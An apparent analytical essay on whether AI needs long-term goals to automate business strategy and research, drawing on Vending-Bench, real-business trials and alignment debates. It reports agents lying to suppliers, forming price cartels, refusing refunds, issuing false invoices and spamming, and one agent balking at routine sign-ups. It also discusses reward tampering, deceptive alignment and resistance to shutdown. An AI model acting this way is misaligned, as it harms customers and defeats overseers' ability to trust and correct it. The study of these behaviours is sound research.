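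The formula still holds, but developers have made dead ends rarer. They now routinely use reinforcement learning to train agents that write software and operate computers. These agents start from models that already contain much of the relevant knowledge, and they can often detect and undo mistakes. Testers at the newsletter Latent.Space, who had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, report that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens (short pieces of text) in a single thread of work.

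In programming, as Barak and Edelman noticed in chess, one can return to an earlier position and try something else. A hospital network can't go back to 2026 to see how it would have done without the cancer center. Rapid progress in software is therefore a poor guide to progress in strategy, unless developers can build simulations realistic enough for AI to practice in.

Barak and Edelman also expected powerful systems to learn most of their abilities from short objectives, such as predicting the next word. A worker who reads ten pages a day reads about two million tokens a year, so a model trained on a trillion tokens has processed the equivalent of 500,000 years of such reading. (The essay gives five million, which does not match its own figures.) They were at least partly right, since models are still trained first to predict text, and training on whole tasks builds on that.

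They also argued that short-term training would reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal helped with the short-term objective. For example, a programming system that earns a separate reward for each task gains nothing by writing a faulty test today that would make tomorrow's task easier. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that short tasks could still produce long-term goals. Whether or not training produces such goals, a company can give an agent one by writing it into the agent's instructions.

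### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, created *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one year. The model is told that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays $2 a day for it. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

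Early models often failed at the simplest part of this work. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which introduced the first version of the benchmark, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops about irrelevant matters and rarely recovered. These failures didn't cluster around the point where a model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

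The best models now work steadily through the whole year. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol came second at $14,428 and cost an eighth as much to run. For at least half of all runs to survive 3,000 messages, the chance that any one message permanently ruins the business must be below about one in 4,300.

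The benchmark's designers estimate that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422, about a third of Astra's balance. The top models stand out by finding good suppliers and bargaining hard, so the difference between models now seems to lie more in business skill than in staying coherent.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the benchmark as a test of reliability over long horizons, which is more accurate than calling it a test of strategy. The model's goal is a year away, but most of its decisions produce results within days or weeks. It never has to choose an industry, train a successor or build a factory. A model that ordered sensibly each week and never lost track of its stock would do well with hardly any long-range plan.

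### Lying and price-fixing

A one-year goal and a simple score have been enough to produce a good deal of misconduct. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The record for some recent models is mixed:

| Model | Average balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
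| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing about 30 times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

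In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. Lying can therefore get a lower price in a single negotiation, but the model with the best score achieved it without lying. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

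Models that behave better have sometimes earned less. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and made less money. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5, and it did not fix prices as Opus 5 had. But the balances in the table come from runs without competitors, where there was no one to fix prices with, so refusing to fix prices cannot explain why Opus 5.5 earned less.

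Several of these failures came from too narrow a focus, not from planning too far ahead. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carry no clear penalty. A shopkeeper who expected to need the same customers for another ten years would have a reason to pay the refunds. The simulation ends after a year and counts only the bank balance, so a good reputation is worth nothing on the last day. Companies that used this scoring rule in real life could expect similar behavior from AI systems with fairly short-term goals.

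One plan looked more like power-seeking. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor its wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." The model reasoned that control over a rival would help it make money, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. Its plan was limited to the vending business that Andon Labs had told it to run, and it may have treated the simulation as a game. Still, it came up with the idea with only an ordinary commercial goal and a one-year horizon.

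### When agents have to work together

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate vending machines at the same location. The models may trade or cooperate, but each is scored separately. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

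Sol can make more in the short run by breaking the price agreement. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest seller. If all three models charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65 a day. If Sol charges a cent less, it sells all 300 and makes $192 that day. But if its rivals respond with a price war that wipes out everyone's profit, Sol would have made more by the third day, $195, if it had kept the agreement.

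A longer goal horizon would therefore favor keeping the agreement, which would hurt customers because the agreement is a cartel. Foresight makes agents more dependable partners, including when they cooperate on something harmful. Opus 5 seems to have been an undependable partner in collusion. TechRepublic reports that it broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also recognized that price-fixing might violate American antitrust law, but later moved toward it anyway.

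Price-fixing was also common in other trials, at least among some models. Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations at Andon Labs. It was also the only model to start one in Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Agents in the Arena are rivals, however, while a hospital's departments are supposed to share a goal. Coordination inside an organization should be easier in one respect, because a manager can reward agents for the joint result and give them all the same records. Latent.Space's testers found that GPT-6 Astra could assign work to other agents, including ones that ran on different models, and evaluate what they produced. This is promising for engineering work, where the manager can test each piece. It is weaker evidence about departments that compete for a budget, because each may have a reason to exaggerate its needs.

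Project Vend, in which Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude run a real shop, also tried dividing the work. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the first phase lost money because mistakes added up and customers talked the agent into discounts. Results improved in the second phase, when the companies introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles. Because they made these changes together, nobody can tell how much dividing the work helped.

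### What happens in real businesses

AI agents have made much less profit from real customers than from simulated ones. Andon Labs judged in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents used tools well and handled small tasks, but were poor at long-term planning and general judgment. None had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. One agent offered customers credit at its happy-hour price, in effect lending them money on terrible terms. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes another machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded it to give away its stock.

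Newer models have not solved the problem. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours, and none earned anything. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and the researchers immediately voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Most of the agents chose to spend most of their time asleep, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

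Andon Labs ran a more orderly trial that began on November 30, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies, with $1,000 per company. Every company had a bank account, a website and the ability to create further agents. The rules required easy refunds and banned unsolicited messages to customers. All 15 companies lost money:

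| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion that 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, attributes more to pessimism than to data. Fable sold same-day funeral programs and permit reports for builders, but spent too much on advertising. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page shows that the funeral company alone lost $503 on two sales.

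Fable may have been fairly close to breaking even. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same advertising and average price, its revenue would have risen to about $1,640, and its combined loss would have fallen from $1,013 to about $70 if the extra orders cost nothing to fulfill. These figures exclude the cost of running the models, and five companies per model over three days in the holiday season are a very small sample.

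Some of the difficulty was unrelated to planning. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to people, but twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. A human manager can sign a contract, prove who they are and take responsibility for a payment, but an AI agent without clear legal authority has to ask a person, give up or give false information.

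### How much of the work needs a long goal horizon?

Most decisions in the hospital table need little more than memory, reliability, authority and some skill at bargaining. AI's memory and reliability have improved quickly, at least in simulation. Companies and legislators can grant AI authority without making any model more strategic. A network could let one agent reschedule staff, another buy supplies up to a fixed sum and a third compare building costs with the budget. Each could finish its work within a week or a month and start again from the shared record.

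The cancer center is different because somebody has to care whether it will be useful in ten years and predict what rivals and regulators will do in the meantime. None of the trials comes close to testing this, since the real businesses in them ran for far less than ten years and the simulated one involves no such decisions. So there is no good evidence yet on whether AI can make these choices better than people do.

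People might keep making these choices for a long time without stopping growth, because strategic decisions can grow in scale, so human strategic work might not have to grow in step with output. A board does not need ten times as long to approve ten cancer centers as to approve one, particularly if AI advisers have compared the sites. Strategy would still be a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, since each good decision would become more valuable as the economy grew.

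Competition could upset this arrangement. If a rival network let an AI system choose sites and it chose slightly better ones, the board would have a reason to do the same, even if the system couldn't explain its choices. Some strategic work also has to happen quickly, as when a competitor offers to buy two of the hospitals. How well developers can divide a chief executive's work will determine whether several limited modules could do it together, without any single system having the long-range goal.

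Even an agent that only coordinates would gain a lot of practical control. To schedule a network of eight hospitals, it would need to know who depends on whom, which supplies are about to run out and whose approval releases money. If its goals extended only a week ahead, it would have little use for that knowledge beyond the schedule. But if the network later replaced it with a more strategic model and left its permissions unchanged, the new model would have that control from the start.

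## Can research be automated without long-range goals?

Many decisions in science, such as opening a cancer center, take ten years to prove right or wrong. Restrepo lists science as a likely bottleneck, and research is also how people learn to automate other work. It produces better robot hands, cheaper batteries and more capable AI models. Automating research would therefore remove one bottleneck and speed up the removal of others. If that required AI systems that pursued results ten years away, companies would have a strong reason to build them.

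### What each step of a project demands

Suppose a laboratory wants to make a home battery that lasts 20 years. The electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge inside the battery, slowly breaks down, and the team hopes to find an additive that protects it. The project might go like this:

| Step | In the battery project | What it mainly demands | Wait before anyone can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
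| Choosing a question | Deciding to study additives at all | Knowing what others have tried, and a sense of what is worth finding out | Years |
| Designing a test | Planning cells with five additives, and some with none | Knowledge of chemistry and statistics | Hours, for an expert reviewer |
| Running it | Building the cells and charging them 2,000 times | Dexterity and reliability | Months |
| Reading the result | Deciding whether an additive helped or the room was cooler | Skepticism | Weeks, if the team repeats the test |
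| Changing course | Giving up on additives and trying a solid electrolyte | Comparing the remaining options | Months or years |

Charging a battery cell 2,000 times takes about 11 months at four hours per cycle. An AI system that ran this test would have a long task horizon, but it would only need to keep each cycle within limits and notice when a cell failed. Designing the test and interpreting the result take far more intelligence, but neither needs a goal that extends beyond the experiment.

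A long goal horizon seems most useful for choosing a question and changing course, since both depend on what the research will be worth years later. But a system can predict that value without pursuing it. A scientist on a grant committee may read 20 proposals in a day and judge which would matter most in ten years, without having a stake in any of them. An AI system such as Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI could rank proposals in the same way.

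This is harder to imagine working for ideas that nobody else believes in. Katalin Karikó worked on messenger RNA for decades, often with little support, before it led to vaccines against Covid-19. That took a persistent goal, and a committee would probably have dropped the project. An institution could instead provide the persistence by funding an unpopular question for 20 years and assigning a new system to it each month, but somebody would still have to choose which unpopular questions to fund.

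### How much of AI research AI can do

AI companies have gone furthest in automating their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents into six kinds of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. All six grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. This measure probably understates the agents' part in planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI says its own staff set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

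A second report followed in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that when researchers gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

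How much research agents can automate depends heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). A training run may last for weeks, but monitoring it consists of many short checks for known signs of trouble. Inference code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on particular hardware, and one mistake can spoil it.

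Length explains only part of the failures. If agents had the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work, their 46% success rate would fall to 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, on tasks twice as long. The actual rate was 35%. Researchers may have been more selective about which long tasks they gave the agents. Agents may also fail at some tasks regardless of length and rarely fail at others.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. These problems look mostly like failures of skill and taste. Poor research judgment may include poor foresight, but agents that get stuck on a few hours of coding are not failing because their goals are too short-range.

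Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the same data that forecasters have greatly overestimated AI. He calculates from benchmark results that the best models in September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work, which is therefore about 12 minutes. The gap is good evidence that real research is messier than benchmarks, but 80% is a high standard for real requests. If a quarter of them were impossible or too vague to carry out, no system could reach 80% on tasks of any length.

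### Is AI research getting faster?

METR examined whether AI assistance had sped up progress at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, it found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, although it had no controlled experiment to prove this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

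Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This finding and the earlier one could both be right. A one-line instruction presumably counts as steering, so a company could double its pace while people steered every change.

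In the forum post *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) uses OpenAI's November charts to question METR's conclusion. Agent use at OpenAI had grown by about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. This would fit a situation in which coding had become abundant and something else, such as computing power, now limited the number of experiments. Progress might still have sped up if researchers were running better experiments.

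### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at running experiments that someone else has specified, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

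Anthropic also gave a group of agents the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched the weak one, and 100% meant that it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. For example, if the weak model got 60% of answers right and the strong model got 80% when trained on correct answers, the researchers' score would correspond to the strong model getting 64.6% right, and the agents' score to 79.4%.

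The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared the results and changed their approach, all to raise a single score. This is the best evidence so far that the middle steps of research don't need a goal beyond the project. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A researcher who wanted the method to be useful next year might have tested whether it transferred during the project.

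In another test, Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared their answers with what the researcher did. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The results show improvement, but they can't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The test also covers only choices that prove good or bad within a session.

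Some scientists already ask AI for help with longer-range choices. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring new directions, the scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to criticize or refine it. Researchers at OpenAI sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credit those ideas to people, but they say the company's coding agent helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

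### Proofs and laboratories

Mathematics shows how far AI can get when the question is already fixed. One example is the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space (a bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space) maps some smaller part of the space into itself, as a spinning globe's rotation does with its axis.

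*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic posted a five-page answer on December 2, signed by Claude. An internal model had constructed a transformation with no nontrivial invariant subspace, so the answer to the problem is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

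A problem like this can occupy a person for a career, so its task horizon is extremely long. But the system that solved it needed no goal beyond the proof. Mathematicians had posed the question long before, and they can check a proof line by line without waiting to see what it leads to. Errors also surface quickly. OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated results on October 6, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

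Laboratory science has no proof checker. The battery team has to wait for its cells to age, and a good result may still turn out to be a fluke. Suppose the project takes 20 months, 11 of them spent charging the cells. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would finish only 1.8 times as fast. The team could heat the cells to age them sooner, but it would then have to show that two months of heating predicts how the cells age over 20 years in a garage. AI could also reduce the number of tests by proposing better additives. Giving the AI system longer-term goals would not reduce any of these obstacles.

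In other sciences, AI seems to have drawn researchers toward familiar questions in some cases and neglected ones in others. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite research showing that natural scientists who adopt AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, while the range of topics under study has narrowed by 4.6%. In drug discovery, AI has helped most with drugs of medium novelty. But after the program AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of proteins, basic research shifted toward proteins whose structures nobody had known.

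### How much the human steps slow research

What if people went on choosing the questions and AI did the rest? Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the weak-link model to AI research itself. AI can do a share α of the research tasks, and a fixed number of researchers do the others. With unlimited AI labor, research output would rise to a ceiling of

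(1/(1−α))^(1/(1−σ))

times what the researchers could produce alone. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution σ. Putting that number into the model gives these multiples of human output:

| AI labor, as a multiple of human labor | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | No limit |

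Progress depends on both the range of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labor each chip supplies. Tadepalli calls these capability and efficiency. If AI can do only half the tasks, a tenfold increase in AI labor adds little, because the tasks left to humans limit progress. If there is only ten times as much AI labor as human labor, extending AI from 90% of the tasks to all of them makes little difference.

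Tadepalli then asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or researchers. This would require the ceiling set by the human tasks and the supply of AI labor to both more than double each time total research to date doubles. Based on recent trends, he estimates that the ceiling would double 3.45 times (range 0.60 to 8.22) and AI labor 1.07 times (range 0.45 to 2.52). Runaway progress occurs in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so the human tasks are usually the less restrictive limit. Estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about that progress.

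People always keep some of the tasks in this model, but their share has to keep shrinking for progress to run away. Tadepalli infers how fast it shrinks from METR's task lengths, assuming that the tasks AI can't do are the long ones. That assumption is doubtful for choosing a research question, which may take an hour and still be the last thing AI learns to do well. If people permanently kept 5% of the tasks, progress could not run away, but it could still reach about 2,200 times what researchers produce alone. A company could therefore gain an enormous amount while people still chose the questions. However, the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and a shortage of it might stop progress long before that limit.

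### Can systems with short-term goals do long research?

Companies may want to automate the remaining choices anyway. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power, Carlsmith considers alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He thinks much of it could be automated without AI that has long-term goals. AI systems could write papers under fairly frequent supervision, run short experiments, look for bugs and try to break security measures. People could consider the long-term effects themselves before acting on the results.

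Carlsmith uses an example about money to argue that even research that is both long and beyond human ability may not require a system with distant goals. Suppose you can't think of a way to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but can recognize a good next step when you see one. An AI system that cares only about your approval of today's suggestion has a reason to suggest a step that helps. Repeating this could get you to the billion, even though that was never the system's goal.

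The same procedure could keep the battery project going for ten years. Each week the system would propose an experiment, and the chemists would reward the system if the experiment looked cheap and informative. They may be able to recognize such an experiment even if they couldn't have thought of it.

Carlsmith has four doubts about this approach. People may be unable to recognize good steps in the hardest research, let alone think of them. Developers may not have enough control over an AI system's goals to keep them short-term. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful system with short-term goals into one with long-term goals. And training systems directly on distant goals may work better.

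The doubt about recognizing good steps applies more to some fields than to others. Mathematicians can check a proof with a computer, but chemists who judge proposals by how promising they look may reward a system for writing persuasively. Carlsmith points out that this would produce plans that look good but fail, which is less dangerous than plans for a takeover. Such plans could still waste years of research. The chemists could guard against this by comparing the system's predictions with the results of each experiment, but those results take months for a battery and much longer for a drug meant to prevent dementia.

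Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised a broader objection in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, arguing that automating research takes a wide range of abilities besides reasoning, including agency. Developments since then partly support them. AI has settled a famous mathematical problem, but agents still fail at most complex inference coding, and reasoning alone can't assemble a battery cell. If research needs nearly every ability that other jobs need, it will be fully automated late, at about the same time as most other work.

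But this kind of agency means carrying a job through many steps and recovering from setbacks. Anthropic's agents did that for 800 hours while pursuing a goal that ended with the project. Scientists combine this ability with ambitions that last decades, but Carlsmith's warning about comparing machines with people applies here too.

The doubt about competition is harder to answer because it depends on what companies want from research. Bazzichi and colleagues model firms that choose between combining similar ideas, which usually works but brings small advances, and combining distant ones, which is riskier but pays more. A successful firm profits until a rival overtakes it. AI makes distant combinations easier, so firms at first become more ambitious. But as AI takes over more of the work, rivals also innovate faster, so an invention that would have earned $10 million a year for ten years may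 earn it for only two. Past some point, firms return to small, safe advances.

In that model, competition weakens the commercial case for ambitious research. A company that expects rivals to overtake it in two years has little use for an AI system that works toward a discovery 15 years away. A government that wants a cure for dementia would have more use for such a system, as would an AI company that thinks a single breakthrough could put it permanently ahead.

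## Does skill at long tasks bring persistent goals?

An AI system could work on a battery project for ten years without having a ten-year goal, with chemists approving each week's experiment. But learning to do such work might give it a long-term goal that nobody asked for. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that skill at long tasks and goal-seeking behavior are more or less the same thing. If so, developers who automate the longest bottleneck tasks will get systems that pursue goals persistently, whether or not the developers want that.

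### Steering back after a surprise

The argument begins with the observation that long tasks rarely go to plan. Suppose an AI system has a year to bring a new home battery to market. A supplier goes bankrupt, some of the cells leak, and a regulator asks for another test. The system can't prepare for everything in advance, so it has to deal with events as they happen. Even if each week brought one of only three possible results, a complete plan for the year would need 3⁵², or about 6 × 10²⁴, branches.

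To succeed reliably, the system must also find a way around each obstacle and then resume working toward the original result. If it took up a new aim after every setback, it probably wouldn't have a battery by the end of the year. Soares calls this persistence wanting "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that the system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles.

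The definition covers only a system's behavior and leaves open what happens inside it. Soares borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. This kind of wanting comes in degrees. A chess program has some of it, since it steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays. In 2023, AI was poor at large engineering projects and showed little wanting. Soares thought it would be at least "an extreme surprise" if AI mastered such projects and still showed little wanting.

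Soares then makes the separate claim, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system may not steer toward the target its developers trained it to reach. Evolution favored people who left many descendants, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Birth control later let them have those things without the descendants. The battery system might likewise steer toward high test scores, which coincided with good batteries during training.

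The danger depends on both claims. A system that persistently pursues what its developers intended is not misaligned, and one that pursues the wrong goal but gives up easily is not very dangerous. A system that persistently pursues the wrong goal might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to overcome.

Some evidence suggests that handling surprises is central to longer work. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built short artificial tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability, then compared agents' results with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, which accounts for about 90% of their variation. These results are preliminary, and strong models tend to do well on most tests,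 so the correlation may partly reflect general ability. A system can also be adaptable without keeping any goal after the job ends.

### Can people change what the system wants?

Paul Christiano replied that Soares overstates the link. If you ask a good AI system how to achieve X, it will suggest ways around each obstacle, so in Soares's sense it wants X. But if you then ask for Y, it may work toward Y just as readily. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants, and someone who can change its goal by typing a new request doesn't have that problem. Christiano thinks the essay is persuasive mostly because it switches between these two meanings of "want".

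Suppose the company cancels the battery after six months and asks for a heat pump instead. A system whose goal came from the request will start on the heat pump, while one with a persistent goal of its own might keep working on the battery, perhaps in secret. Both could have been equally good at making batteries, so the company could not have used skill at the long task to tell which system it had.

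One defender of the essay answered that Christiano was jumping ahead, and that people should first accept that skill at long tasks brings wanting, then ask whether they will be able to see and control what AI systems want. That is a fair reading of the essay's title, but it leaves the second question unanswered. The second question is more important because a goal that people can see and replace is much less dangerous than one they can't.

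Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, responded by predicting that AI would be able to do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without "general, cross-situational goal-directedness". He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that readers would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If that happened, he gave an 85% chance that an AI about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it, which puts the chance of both at about 60%. A critic pointed out that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", and that this was nearly the whole disagreement. Even an excellent novel would therefore have settled only the first part of the forecast, about the quality of the writing.

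Turner expected most agency to come from scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that prompts it to make a plan, criticize the plan, carry it out and review the result. People can read and edit this software, so they control the goal. This was a reasonable description of agents in 2023, but a commenter in the same discussion warned that it would stop being true if developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning and most of an agent's ability came from that training. Developers have since used a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the good behavior of the 2023 agents is weak evidence about today's agents, although Christiano's distinction between the two meanings still holds.

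Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, later reviewed the essay and found its main point correct but obvious. AI did not pursue long-term goals by itself, which disappointed investors and relieved people worried about AI risk. Companies that build AI that does pursue such goals remove the reason for that relief. But Byrnes described three ways this might still turn out well.

A system could have the goals of finishing its task and acting with integrity, and put integrity first whenever the two conflicted, as a conscientious employee does. Developers might also be able to shape the system's goals so that betrayal never looked attractive. Byrnes thinks that rewarding sensible steps instead of results could do this in principle, but he doubts that it would be practical. People could also choose not to build AI that pursues long-term goals on its own, and keep humans involved in the AI's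 decisions. Economic pressure makes that choice hard to keep to, particularly if the work is a bottleneck to growth.

### How short tasks could produce long-term goals

Christiano disagrees with Soares, but he is not optimistic about training. Commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay, he described two ways AI systems could acquire long-term goals even if developers trained them only on short tasks. One begins with *outcome-based training*, which rewards a system for the final result, however it got there.

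A company might train an AI system to write software for its online shop, rewarding it whenever a program runs for a day without complaints. The system can earn the reward by writing good code or by writing code that hides the complaints. Christiano thinks small cases of such tampering are likely and not a big deal. The trouble begins when the company discovers the tampering two months later, after talking to customers, and trains the system not to do it again.

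The system could stop tampering in response to this training. But it could also come to care about outcomes over a longer period, and tamper only where nobody will find out even after months. The company would then have selected for a goal that extends far beyond the one day's work it wanted. If the company keeps correcting every problem it finds, the remaining problems will be ones it can't detect.

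This selection can happen without retraining. Suppose a company uses 100 systems, of which 95 have short-term goals and tamper at the first opportunity. The other five have long-term goals and behave well for now. If the company catches and removes 90% of the tamperers, the share of systems with long-term goals rises from 5% to about 34%.

Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. He did not separately estimate the chance that attempts to stop the tampering would create long-term goals.

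The other route is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training to protect a goal its developers did not intend. Suppose training produces a system that wants there to be as many batteries as possible in 2100. If the system understands that it is in training, it has a reason to do well on every exercise, because otherwise training would change its goal. Almost any distant goal would give it the same reason, whereas the few short-term goals that would lead to equally good results all amount to wanting a high score on the current exercise. Training on short tasks could therefore favor distant goals simply because many more of them lead to good results.

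Christiano estimated a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes. He called the idea speculative but plausible. Watching the system's behavior would not help much, since a system trying to get a good score will behave in whatever way earns one.

One of the essay's authors replied that nobody can yet predict which kinds of goals training favors. The author added that deception would overturn the essay's conclusion only if it arose extremely consistently, because otherwise people could use the systems whose goals had stayed short-term. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much less bad than consistent deception, and thought it more likely, but pointed out that people might be unable to tell which systems were deceptive.

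The same author doubted that companies would overlook tampering, because a dishonest AI system would hurt its owner much as a dishonest accountant hurts an employer. Another commenter answered that companies could easily train the system until the visible problem disappeared, and never learn whether they had removed the cause or only the signs.

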